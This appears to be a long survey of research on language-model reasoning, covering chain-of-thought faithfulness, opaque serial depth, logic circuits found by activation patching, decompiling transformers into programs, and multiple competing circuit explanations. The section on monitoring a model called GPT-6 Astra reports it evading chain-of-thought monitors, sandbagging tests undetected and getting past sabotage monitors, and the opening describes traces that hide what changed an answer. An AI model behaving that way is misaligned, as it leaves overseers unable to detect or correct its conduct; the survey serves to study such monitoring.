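These rates apply only to answers that a hint changed, so they don't show how often ordinary traces are unfaithful. A trace that leaves out the hint might still report other steps that contributed to the answer, and one that mentions the hint might misdescribe its influence. The test does show that a plausible argument for option C can omit the factor that changed the answer to C.

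Many users see only the final answer and a short explanation, which are even less informative. In 55.4% of the cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its answer to the user. The paper also mentions experiments by other researchers in which models kept writing reasoning after their internal values indicated that they had settled on an answer.

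### When a task needs the written steps

There is a good argument that traces are sometimes much stronger evidence than this. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing the next token. For example, Zhang and colleagues built a version of BERT by hand in which twelve layers were enough for ten rounds of chaining. That design could not solve a puzzle that needed forty rounds unless it could write down intermediate results and read them back.

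Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make the argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* by defining a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps. They calculate upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. For a standard transformer, the depth is proportional to the number of layers, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). If a problem takes a longer series of steps than this depth allows, the model has to do some of the work in its written text.

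Experiments support this for some tasks. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports on small transformers that had to combine two facts, as in finding the birthplace of someone's employer. A network that wrote no steps failed. In a network that did write steps, the researchers traced which internal values affected the answer and found a clear step-by-step chain of influence. They found no such chain in networks trained to write steps for comparing and sorting, tasks that other networks could do without written steps. The collapse of swapped traces on long word problems fits the same pattern, as does the earlier finding that Qwen 3 did little better than chance on logic puzzles until it could write its steps.

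The argument is consistent with the results on hints. Giving in to a user's suggestion of option C takes almost no serial computation, so a model doesn't need to write it down. A trace is therefore probably better evidence of how a model carried out a long calculation than of why it favoured one option. Even for long calculations, the argument shows only that the model uses the text for part of the computation. The network trained on shuffled traces depended on text that nobody could follow, and Puduppully and colleagues note that a necessary trace can still contain a wrong derivation.

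### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

AI companies rely on traces to catch models that misbehave, for instance by cheating on a task. This requires traces to be monitorable, which is a narrower property than faithfulness. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a trace is monitorable to the extent that it contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. For example, a trace could leave out half of a calculation and still reveal that the model cheated.

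OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it for most lengths of output.

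OpenAI adds that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in code within ordinary text, and infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is what the argument from serial depth would predict, but it is only partly reassuring, because a harmful act may not require a long calculation.

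A change of architecture could weaken the argument. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped transformers, which pass their internal values through the same layers several times. Each pass allows more steps before the model has to write anything. The experts feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until models could reason at length without leaving a readable record, but they didn't claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* argues that companies should disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how long a calculation must be before a model has to write part of it down.

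## Circuits and programs recovered from trained models

Researchers can look for a model's rule in its internal values instead of trusting what it writes. They usually look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components said to carry out a particular behaviour. In a transformer, every token has its own list of numbers, and each layer updates these lists in two ways. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and blocks called MLPs transform each token's numbers separately. A language model with eight billion weights has around a thousand heads, so explaining how it solves logic problems would be much simpler if its answers depended mostly on thirty of them.

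The two standard tests for a proposed circuit are whether it is sufficient, meaning that its values are enough to produce the behaviour, and whether it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour breaks down without it. More than one circuit may pass both tests.

### Patching one value at a time

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models pairs of problems like this one:

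- **Clean:** A is true, B is false, C = (not A or not B). C is …
- **Corrupted:** A is true, B is true, C = (not A or not B). C is …

The right answer is "True" for the clean problem, because B is false, and "False" for the corrupted one. The two prompts differ in a single word. Activation patching uses this difference to find where the network keeps the information that decides the answer:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the values at every layer and token.
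2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the probabilities of "True" and "False".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the values with the saved ones. Let the rest of the network continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved towards "True".
5. Repeat for the other layers and tokens.

The measure is the probability of "True" minus the probability of "False". Suppose these probabilities are 10% and 90% on the corrupted prompt, and 70% and 30% after the patch. The measure rises from −0.8 to 0.4, so the patch has an effect of 1.2.

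Patching the word "true" after B in the first layer nearly turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one, so a large effect there is expected. The later layers are more informative. In Qwen3-8B, patching had the largest effect at the truth value in the early layers, at the last token of the formula in the middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Patching other tokens had little effect.

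Patching can't detect anything the two prompts have in common. Chen and colleagues also tried putting the formula before the facts. This kind of transformer processes tokens from left to right, so the values at the formula's tokens were identical in both runs. Patching them changed nothing, though the model could still have relied on them heavily.

### Where the facts go in a logic problem

Chen and colleagues built 20,000 pairs with the facts before the formula and 20,000 with the formula first. The pairs covered eleven rules of propositional logic, including De Morgan's laws, with random variable names and one or two steps of reasoning. All four models tested (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) handled the facts mainly in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late layers, whichever order the prompt used.

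The researchers also sorted attention heads into three roles. Splitting heads concentrate on the commas between parts of the problem, transmission heads gather information at the end of each part, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. To test whether the heads were necessary, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with averages, which carry no information about the specific problem. The table gives the resulting change in the probability difference for Qwen3-14B when the facts came first. A negative number means a shift away from the correct answer.

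| Heads replaced | 8 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| Random heads without a role | +0.02 | +0.04 |

This is good evidence that the heads matter in Qwen3-14B, but the evidence is much weaker for the other two families. In Mistral, replacing random heads also did a lot of damage, and in Llama the three roles were hard to tell apart. The analysis also covers only pairs in which a model got both problems right. Llama did so for 38.4% of pairs when the facts came first, and random guessing would give 25%, so many of its successes may have been lucky.

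The circuit seems to depend on form, since the same stages appeared for all eleven rules and for random letters. But the problems had no content that could have interfered, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the stages would also appear in ordinary language. They also don't know what the MLPs compute, including whether they carry out operations such as "or". The study therefore shows how the facts reach the point where the model computes its answer, but not which rule it applies there, since a network that treated "or" as "and" could move the facts in the same way.

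### Choosing premises and rules in a written deduction

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied models that write out their deductions. The prompt contains several solved examples, followed by a new problem with facts such as "V is true" and conditionals such as "If D, J then N". In each line of its trace, the model picks one or two known facts, applies a numbered conditional to them and adds the result to the list of facts.

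Most tokens in such a trace are predictable. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of the tokens to which the models gave a probability below 0.8 came where the model had to choose which premise to use, whether to add a second premise, or which conditional to apply. Choosing the first premise is difficult because it must already be on the list, some conditional must apply to it, and it must fit the search method used in the examples. For instance, a depth-first search might take F next where a breadth-first search would take A.

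For each decision, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed by one change that should alter the choice, such as a replaced fact, a rewritten conditional or a different search method in the examples. They identified the heads that read the changed information by patching at the changed words, and the heads that used it by patching at the token just before the decision. The reading heads were mostly in earlier layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right conditional by more than 30 percentage points on average. In the Qwen models, restoring the best head raised it by more than 12 points.

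The researchers then zeroed out about 3% of the attention heads. Accuracy on inference steps fell to nearly zero, from roughly 65% for Qwen3-8B and about 50% for Llama. Removing a random 3% did much less harm. Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% on ProntoQA and 29.2% on ProofWriter, two established collections of logic problems. Guessing would give about the same results, since the problems have two and three possible answers respectively. Phi-4 still wrote traces in the right format, but the steps were wrong.

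Nguyen and colleagues found these heads using problems with single letters, but removing them also hurt performance on problems from other collections, so the circuit probably doesn't depend on the letters. It might depend on the layout of the trace, which stayed the same. The circuit also doesn't seem to be only for deduction, because removing all of its heads lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, substantially more than removing random heads did. Random heads are also a fairly weak comparison, because many of them may do little on any task. A stricter test would remove heads that matter just as much for an unrelated task and check whether the model can still make the deductions.

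### Testing a condition and choosing a word

Modus ponens has to work for any "p" and any "q". Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, looked for separate components that check whether "p" holds and that pick out "q". Their prompts state a rule, such as "dog" for numbers greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, give eight examples, and end with a new number. They patched values into a base prompt from three others:

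| Prompt | Rule | Number | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Above 5 dog, otherwise cat | 8 | true | dog |
| New number | Above 5 dog, otherwise cat | 3 | false | cat |
| Swapped words | Above 5 cat, otherwise dog | 8 | true | cat |
| Both changes | Above 5 cat, otherwise dog | 3 | false | dog |

Suppose the researchers copy the values at the last token from "Swapped words" into the base prompt. If those values represent whether the condition holds, the model should still answer "dog", because the condition is true in both prompts. If they represent the answer itself, the model should answer "cat". Copying from "Both changes" should have the opposite results.

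In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patching layer 22 from "Swapped words" never changed the answer, while patching it from "Both changes" nearly always did. So the values at that layer represented the condition. At layer 23, patching from "Swapped words" changed the answer 99% of the time and patching from "Both changes" never did, so the values there represented the answer.

Thavarasa and Sukumar tested three models with rules in six languages. They fixed in advance a criterion for whether a model tests a rule's condition separately, and 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language met it, while the other narrowly missed. In English, Gemma-3-4B also showed a similar stage for other conditions, such as whether a number is one of 2, 3, 5 and 7, or whether a letter is a vowel. These results are unusually good evidence of a component that is general in form. However, the values at layer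 22 might represent the number itself. The researchers argue against this but didn't run the obvious check of patching between prompts that have the same number and different thresholds, so that the condition is true in one and false in the other.

They found nothing comparable for choosing the word. A search found a combination of late-layer values that switched "dog" and "cat" in every new example, but the same combination switched "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, it still worked on "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so it is specific to those two words and not to a language. Without the test on "fox" and "owl", the combination would have looked like a general mechanism for selecting answers.

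The models do follow the rule with "fox" and "owl", so something in them must handle new words. By the late layers a network has to produce one particular word, and it would be surprising if the difference between "dog" and "cat" also separated "fox" from "owl". A general mechanism could be how attention heads fetch the right word from the prompt. Thavarasa and Sukumar also tested groups of heads, but found no group that only chose the word.

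### Syllogisms and conclusions that are valid by accident

In earlier work on syllogisms, Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas patched between two prompts, which Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) describe in *Position*. The clean prompt is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which should continue with "C". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "B" with "Q", so the premises no longer connect. Kim and colleagues reported a circuit that suppresses the middle term, B, leaving C as the most likely word. They judged the circuit necessary and sufficient where the models were accurate, and found similar patterns in several model families.

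The circuit works with letters, which suggests that it depends on form. But Kim and colleagues found that other heads, which carry knowledge of the world, partly interfere with it. This could help explain why many language models judge a syllogism partly by whether its conclusion is believable.

However, suppressing the middle term is not a valid rule. "All A are B" and "all C are B" don't imply that all A are C, but B is still the term the premises share, and suppressing it could again leave C. A patching experiment that uses only valid syllogisms can't show whether the circuit makes this mistake.

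Chan and colleagues make a general argument of this kind about base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the later training that rewards good answers. They start from two circuits that other researchers found in such models. One completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary", by identifying the names and suppressing the one that has occurred twice. The other, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the model will predict "Potter" the next time it sees "Harry".

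Given the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,", the first circuit gives "Sam", the name that occurs only once, and the second continues with "made dinner". This conclusion is valid by modus ponens. If the second premise is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same two circuits give "Ann had lunch", which is invalid because it affirms the consequent. On this account, both conclusions result from copying rather than logical inference.

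Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models, with between half a billion and 32 billion weights, on 7,600 prompts of each form. Most of the models gave the predicted conclusion to most prompts of both forms. The exceptions avoided the fallacy without recognising it, usually because they mixed up the phrases or changed the tense.

The researchers didn't examine the internals of these 13 models, so the results are consistent with the copying circuits but don't show that the models use them. The results do show that most of the models would accept a fallacy about as readily as a valid argument, which a test set with only valid arguments would not have revealed.

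Copying can't explain every result in the other experiments. In Chen and colleagues' problems, changing B from false to true changes the correct answer but leaves every name where it was. In the experiments with "dog" and "cat", the answer depends on whether 8 is greater than 5. The by-product explanation is much more plausible for syllogisms and conditionals, where the conclusion is a phrase the model can copy from the prompt.

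Copying can also be the right method. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether an implication such as A → E follows from five others, such as K → F, C → D, B → C, A → B and D → E. The network learned to write out the chain link by link, largely using heads that resemble induction heads. Given "C →", such a head finds the earlier "C →" and copies the D that came after it. The network therefore moves only from the if-part to the then-part, as a valid rule should. So we can't tell whether a model reasons validly just from the presence of induction heads, because that depends on what the heads copy and when.

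Chan and colleagues also argue that findings about base models may not carry over to models trained to follow instructions, because that later training rewards correct answers. They are right that nobody should assume the findings carry over, but the later training could still leave the copying circuits in place. Giving instruction-trained models both forms of argument and patching between them would test this directly.

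### Neurons as reasons

Philosophers have proposed another way to read the values inside a network. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat the activity of each neuron, one of the numbers that a network computes, as a reason for or against propositions such as "the image shows a 3". They record a neuron's value on each of a sample of inputs, and call the resulting list its reasons vector. To find out how strongly the neuron supports a proposition, they multiply the probability of each input by e to the power of the neuron's value on it, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and compare the odds:

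strength = ½ ln(odds afterwards / odds before).

Suppose two of four equally likely images show a 3. A neuron has the value 1 on these two and 0 on the others. The odds of a 3 rise from 1 to e, or about 2.7, so the neuron supports "the image shows a 3" with strength 0.5. One neuron can support several propositions, and the vectors of a group of neurons add up.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested this method on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. They took images of other digits, found the 20 neurons in one layer that most strongly supported a chosen digit, and changed those neurons' values drastically. For seven of the ten digits, the network then gave the chosen digit about 60% of the time. Changing the neurons that counted most strongly against the correct digit almost always made the network give a wrong answer. The first result is better evidence for the method,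 because almost any serious damage could make a network answer wrongly, but it would rarely produce one particular wrong answer.

A reason in this sense can still be bad, since its strength depends on the sample. If most of the logic puzzles with many conditionals in a sample have the answer "yes", a neuron that counts conditionals would strongly support "yes". The method could help a developer find that neuron, but she would need to know some logic to see that it shouldn't influence the answer.

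### Addition on a clock face

Sometimes researchers recover a whole algorithm. The best-known case is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023. It had learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, and the network turned out to work in roughly that way:

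1. It represents each number *a* as an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and stores the angle's sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two angles using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This has its highest value, 1, when *c* is the correct remainder.

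With a single value of *k*, the best wrong answers would score about 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores for a few values of *k*, so a wrong answer that nearly ties for one of them scores lower for the others. Nanda and colleagues supported this account by removing frequencies from the computation. The network failed without the few it relied on but still did well when the rest were removed.

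This explains why the network correctly answers sums it never saw in training. Even without this explanation, a developer could establish that the network is right by trying all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

Language models handle far more sums, and their method seems less tidy. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that several models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a sparse set of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the probability of certain answers. For 36 + 59, one neuron might make every answer between 90 and 100 more likely, and another might do the same for every answer ending in 5, so both would raise the probability of 95. The researchers concluded that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor simply memorise sums.

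Later findings only partly agree. The two parallel calculations that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 look much like a pair of such heuristics. But in the same year Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that some medium-sized language models store numbers along a helix and add them by a method close to the clock. The response of a neuron that detects answers ending in 5 repeats every ten numbers, as an angle repeats after each full turn, so the two accounts may partly be different descriptions of the same values.

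The difference matters for numbers outside the usual range. Knowing that a model has a general method for adding gives us a reason to expect correct answers to longer sums. Knowing that it uses a bag of heuristics does not, because the bag may lack the right heuristics for numbers that were rare in training.

### Turning a network into a short program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic way to recover algorithms from transformers. RASP is a small programming language for the kinds of computation that transformers can do. The paper's version has four main operations. "Select" scores how much each position should draw on each earlier one, "aggregate" averages information using those scores, a third operation transforms the information at each position separately, and "project" turns the result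 into scores for the next token.

The method works in three stages:

1. Rewrite the whole network as a program, with a separate variable for every path that information can take. The rewriting is exact if a rescaling step inside the network, called layer normalisation, can be replaced by a fixed linear one.
2. Delete every part that makes hardly any difference to the output.
3. Replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations, such as "same token" or "one position back", where this preserves the behaviour.

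One network, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, became a program of 16,201,616 lines at the first stage. Pruning reduced the program to three lines. It computes each character's share of the string and outputs the character with the largest share.

Another program copies a string in which no character occurs twice. Each position first stores the character just before it. To find the next character, the program looks for the position whose stored character matches the one it has just written, and copies the character there. If it has just written "a" while copying "cat", it finds the "t", which has "a" stored as its predecessor. This program is an induction head written as code. The code also makes clear why the method can fail when characters repeat. "Banana" contains three "a"s, so when the program has just written an "a", that character doesn't determine how much of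 the word has been copied.

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers, each on a single task, on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a recovered program as a success if it matched the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

| | Tasks | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, network handles longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
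| Algorithmic tasks, network fails on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, network handles longer inputs | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, network fails on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |

The networks that handled inputs longer than those in training were mostly the ones that contained short programs, as one would expect if a general rule is what lets a network do this. The researchers suggest that the other networks rely on more tangled mechanisms. But for five formal languages, the method also failed on networks that did handle longer inputs, so failing to recover a program is weak evidence that there isn't one. The researchers have not applied the method to language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a simple program, though parts of one might be.

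A recovered program can be checked for inputs that nobody has tested. One of Huang and colleagues' networks reads strings of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, and lists which symbols may come next. The recovered program allows an opening bracket if openings so far outnumber closings by fewer than four, a closing bracket if openings outnumber closings at all, and the end of the string if the numbers are equal. The number of openings minus the number of closings is the current depth, so a reader can see that the program is right for strings of any length, which tests on strings of up to 150 brackets could not establish.

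The network could still be wrong about some strings, especially long ones. The program matched it on at least 90% of test inputs, but perhaps not all. The network also works with proportions of the string instead of counts, and one extra bracket is a smaller proportion of a longer string. Small inaccuracies that are harmless at 150 brackets could therefore cause errors at 10,000. Ruling out such errors would require a proof about the network's actual weights.

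Reading a program recovered from a network can also reveal mistakes that testing has missed. The program recovered from a network that sorts numbers works by repeatedly looking for the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. If a list contains 4 twice, the program will presumably write 4 once and leave out the second. Tests on lists without repeated numbers would never expose this mistake, but a developer who reads the program would know to test lists with repeated numbers.

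## Whether an internal explanation is the only one that fits

Suppose researchers find that the values inside a network that solves logic puzzles match every step of chaining the conditionals. If those values match another algorithm equally well, such as one that chains for three rounds and then counts, they don't show that the network will chain correctly on longer puzzles than anyone has tried. Kripke's "quus" example raised this problem for a person's answers. The same problem can arise for a network's internal values, even though researchers can read and change all of them.

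### The alignment score

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that a computer can check a very large number of candidate explanations. An explanation in their sense has two parts, an algorithm and a mapping that says which neurons hold the value of each variable in the algorithm. The alignment score, known as intervention interchange accuracy, tests both parts together. It uses activation patching, but the algorithm has to predict the result of every patch:

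1. Choose two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*.
2. Run the algorithm on *b*, but give one variable the value it has on *s*. Record the output.
3. Run the network on *b*, but give the neurons mapped to that variable the values they have on *s*. Record the output.
4. Repeat for every pair of inputs.

With *n* possible inputs, the score for that variable is

(number of pairs on which the two outputs agree) / *n*².

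Consider a hypothetical network that says whether exactly one of A and B is true, a function called XOR. Each of its neurons computes NAND, which is 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and is 1 otherwise:

- N = NAND(A, B)
- L = NAND(A, N)
- R = NAND(B, N)
- output = NAND(L, R)

The table compares three algorithms that all compute XOR. N is 0 only when A and B are both true, L is 0 only when A alone is true, and R is 0 only when B alone is true. The four possible inputs form 16 pairs.

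| Algorithm | Variables and their neurons | Score for each variable |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is true, and not both | "both" at N | 16/16 |
| "Only A" or "only B" | "only A" at L, "only B" at R | 16/16 |
| Exactly one of "only A" and "only B" | "only A" at L, "only B" at R | 15/16 |

The last algorithm loses a point when only B is true in the base and only A is true in the source. Copying L from the source then makes "only A" and "only B" both true, which no ordinary input can do. The algorithm outputs 0 but the network outputs 1, so patching can distinguish algorithms that agree on every input.

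It doesn't distinguish the other two algorithms. Méloux and colleagues would count them as incompatible because they describe different computations. Yet both seem to be true of this network, since N comes at an earlier stage than L and R, so a second perfect score doesn't always mean one of the explanations is false.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer on all the validation data when the rest of the network was deleted. When they read every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, they found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit. They also tested two algorithms that both got perfect alignment scores, and found 159 different ways to map them onto the network.

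The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. A larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

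Some of this variety comes from describing neurons that have more than two levels as if they had only two. One XOR circuit has 24 readings. In half of them, a certain neuron computes NAND, and in the other half it computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. The cutoff between "0" and "1" is −0.003 in the NAND readings and 0.321 in the NOR readings. Both cutoffs work because the neuron's value is highest when neither input is true, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. If we instead describe the neuron as counting true inputs, the two readings no longer conflict.

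These networks are also of limited use for studying reliability. Apart from some added noise, XOR has only four inputs, and every perfect explanation gives the right answer on all four. The explanations describe different mechanisms, but there are no untried inputs on which their answers could differ. With a language model, two explanations can give the same answers on every prompt that anyone has tested and different answers on others.

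### Different circuits in language models

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each input contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the models had to predict the target. The words came from one of four bands, from less common to very common, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers' program went through the connections between a model's components and removed each one that made little difference to the output. They ran it on three samples of each kind of input for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

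In the largest model, two circuits shared on average less than 40% of their combined connections. Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more (38.5%) than circuits from different bands (36.6%), so most of the variation came from rerunning the search on a new sample. Circuits from different samples of one band were nearly equally accurate on each other's test data.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the model copies rare and common words differently, because some connections appeared in the circuits for only one frequency band. They started with the connections found for every kind of input and added the ones found for a single band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, so the added connections were useful for copying in general. They conclude that the search picks one circuit from a class of interchangeable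 ones.

They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised list after another. The method found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a much less reassuring conclusion. He varied the analysis while keeping the model, GPT-2 small, and the task fixed. The task was to supply the missing name in sentences such as one about John giving Mary a bottle. He tried combinations of search methods, ways of disabling connections, measures of success and other settings, all taken from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

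Mahale then had a program turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, located the behaviour in many components in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, located it in a few components in late layers. Much of the difference was about circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. But among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still led to statements that named different layers as responsible.

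### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale presents his results as evidence against the idea of a class of interchangeable circuits. The table compares the two studies. Overlap is the average share of two circuits' combined connections that appear in both, and agreement is how often two circuits are both right or both wrong about an example.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
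| Main task | Copying a random word | Choosing a name |
| What varied | The words | The analysis, prompts and samples |
| Connections per circuit | About 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Overlap | 37% to 79% | 14% |
| Agreement | 78% to 93%, without the smallest model | 60% |

Agreement can be high by chance. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 81% of examples and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Mahale corrects for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. His circuits scored 0.015. Even large, accurate circuits hardly ever failed on the same examples more often than chance would predict.

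Makou and colleagues do not correct their reported agreement for chance. Their circuits for the four larger models were right 88% to 96% of the time on average. If their errors were unrelated, circuits this accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Their circuits might therefore have a kappa close to zero too.

The conflict seems to be largely about what "interchangeable" means. Makou and colleagues have good evidence that their circuits do about equally well on average and that the extra connections aren't specialised for one band. Mahale has good evidence that his circuits fail on different examples, but all of these findings could be true of the same set of circuits.

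Neither result settles how many mechanisms there are. Many of Mahale's circuits are poor explanations. A third have only ten connections, and the least accurate are right about 51% of the time, when choosing between the two names at random would be right 50% of the time. GPT-2 small gets nearly all such sentences right, so most of the circuits' errors must come from disabling the rest of the model. These errors could differ from circuit to circuit even if the intact model used a single mechanism. They also mean that a circuit doesn't reliably predict which sentences the intact model will get wrong.

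A fairer comparison would run both designs on the same model and task and correct the agreement for chance. Mahale plans a replication on Pythia-160m, one of the models in the other study, but with the name task instead of the copying task.

### Explanations that make the same predictions

One response is that a unique explanation isn't necessary. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists can describe a moving body in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms, which use different basic quantities but predict the same motion. An engineer can use either. Similarly, if every explanation that fits a network predicts the same answers on new inputs, a user who cares about those answers doesn't have to choose between them.

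This seems right if the explanations agree on the new inputs, but they may not, even if they agree on the inputs researchers used to find them. The largest Pythia model copied the target at least 92.9% of the time in every word-frequency band. Circuits from its two less common bands were right on 92.1% of sequences of more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were right on only 71.7% of sequences of less common words. Someone who had found only a common-word circuit would have expected the model to make far more mistakes on rarer words than it does. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the rarer-word circuits are larger and contain most of the other circuits' connections.

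It is also unclear when two explanations should count as equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction, the theory behind the alignment score, gives only a yes-or-no answer to whether an algorithm matches a network. Most explanations of language models match their models only partly, and two that each match 90% of the time could fail on entirely different inputs. The paper suggests measuring distances between computations instead.

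Even if all the explanations agreed, they could still be wrong about the network. If researchers found them all by studying short puzzles, the explanations might all predict that the network will chain inferences correctly on long puzzles, when it counts instead.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend that researchers use simplicity and other explanatory virtues to choose between explanations of a model. They mention a case in which two teams published apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradicted each other.

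The simplicity of an explanation can be measured by the number of entities in it, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. An explanation with two attention heads that have complicated roles has fewer entities than one with five heads that all do the same simple thing, but it may take longer to describe. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can determine which explanation to choose, because it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation just for having one more neuron. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left several candidates.

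A related virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this with the score

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score. This penalises exceptions that don't help to fit the data.

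Simplicity and hardness to vary can both favour the wrong explanation of the network that chains for three rounds and then counts. Suppose researchers study it only on puzzles that need three rounds or fewer. "It chains until there is nothing new to add" and "it chains for three rounds and then counts" fit the data equally well. Simplicity favours the first explanation because it is shorter. Hardness to vary favours it too, because adding the switch to counting would make it more complex without improving its accuracy on those puzzles. But the first explanation leads to false predictions on puzzles that need more than three rounds, which the researchers haven't tested.

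We can rely on simplicity here only if we have a reason to think that training tends to produce simple algorithms. Sometimes it does, as with the network that adds numbers on a clock face. But the evidence that some language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics suggests that it often doesn't.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value fruitfulness, the success of an explanation on data that weren't available when someone proposed it. They give circuit explanations a poor rating for this. Fruitfulness bears directly on whether a rule will hold on untried inputs, but researchers can measure it only by trying some of them. (They are more hopeful about judging an explanation by the length of the proofs it makes possible.)

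### Stronger interventions

Researchers can also reject explanations by changing the network's values in more demanding ways. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a small study of models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a model that was answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But the preference hardly changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals. The neurons apparently provide a nearly constant signal that the model needs whatever the question is, although the zeroing result alone would usually count as evidence that they help the model recall the capital.

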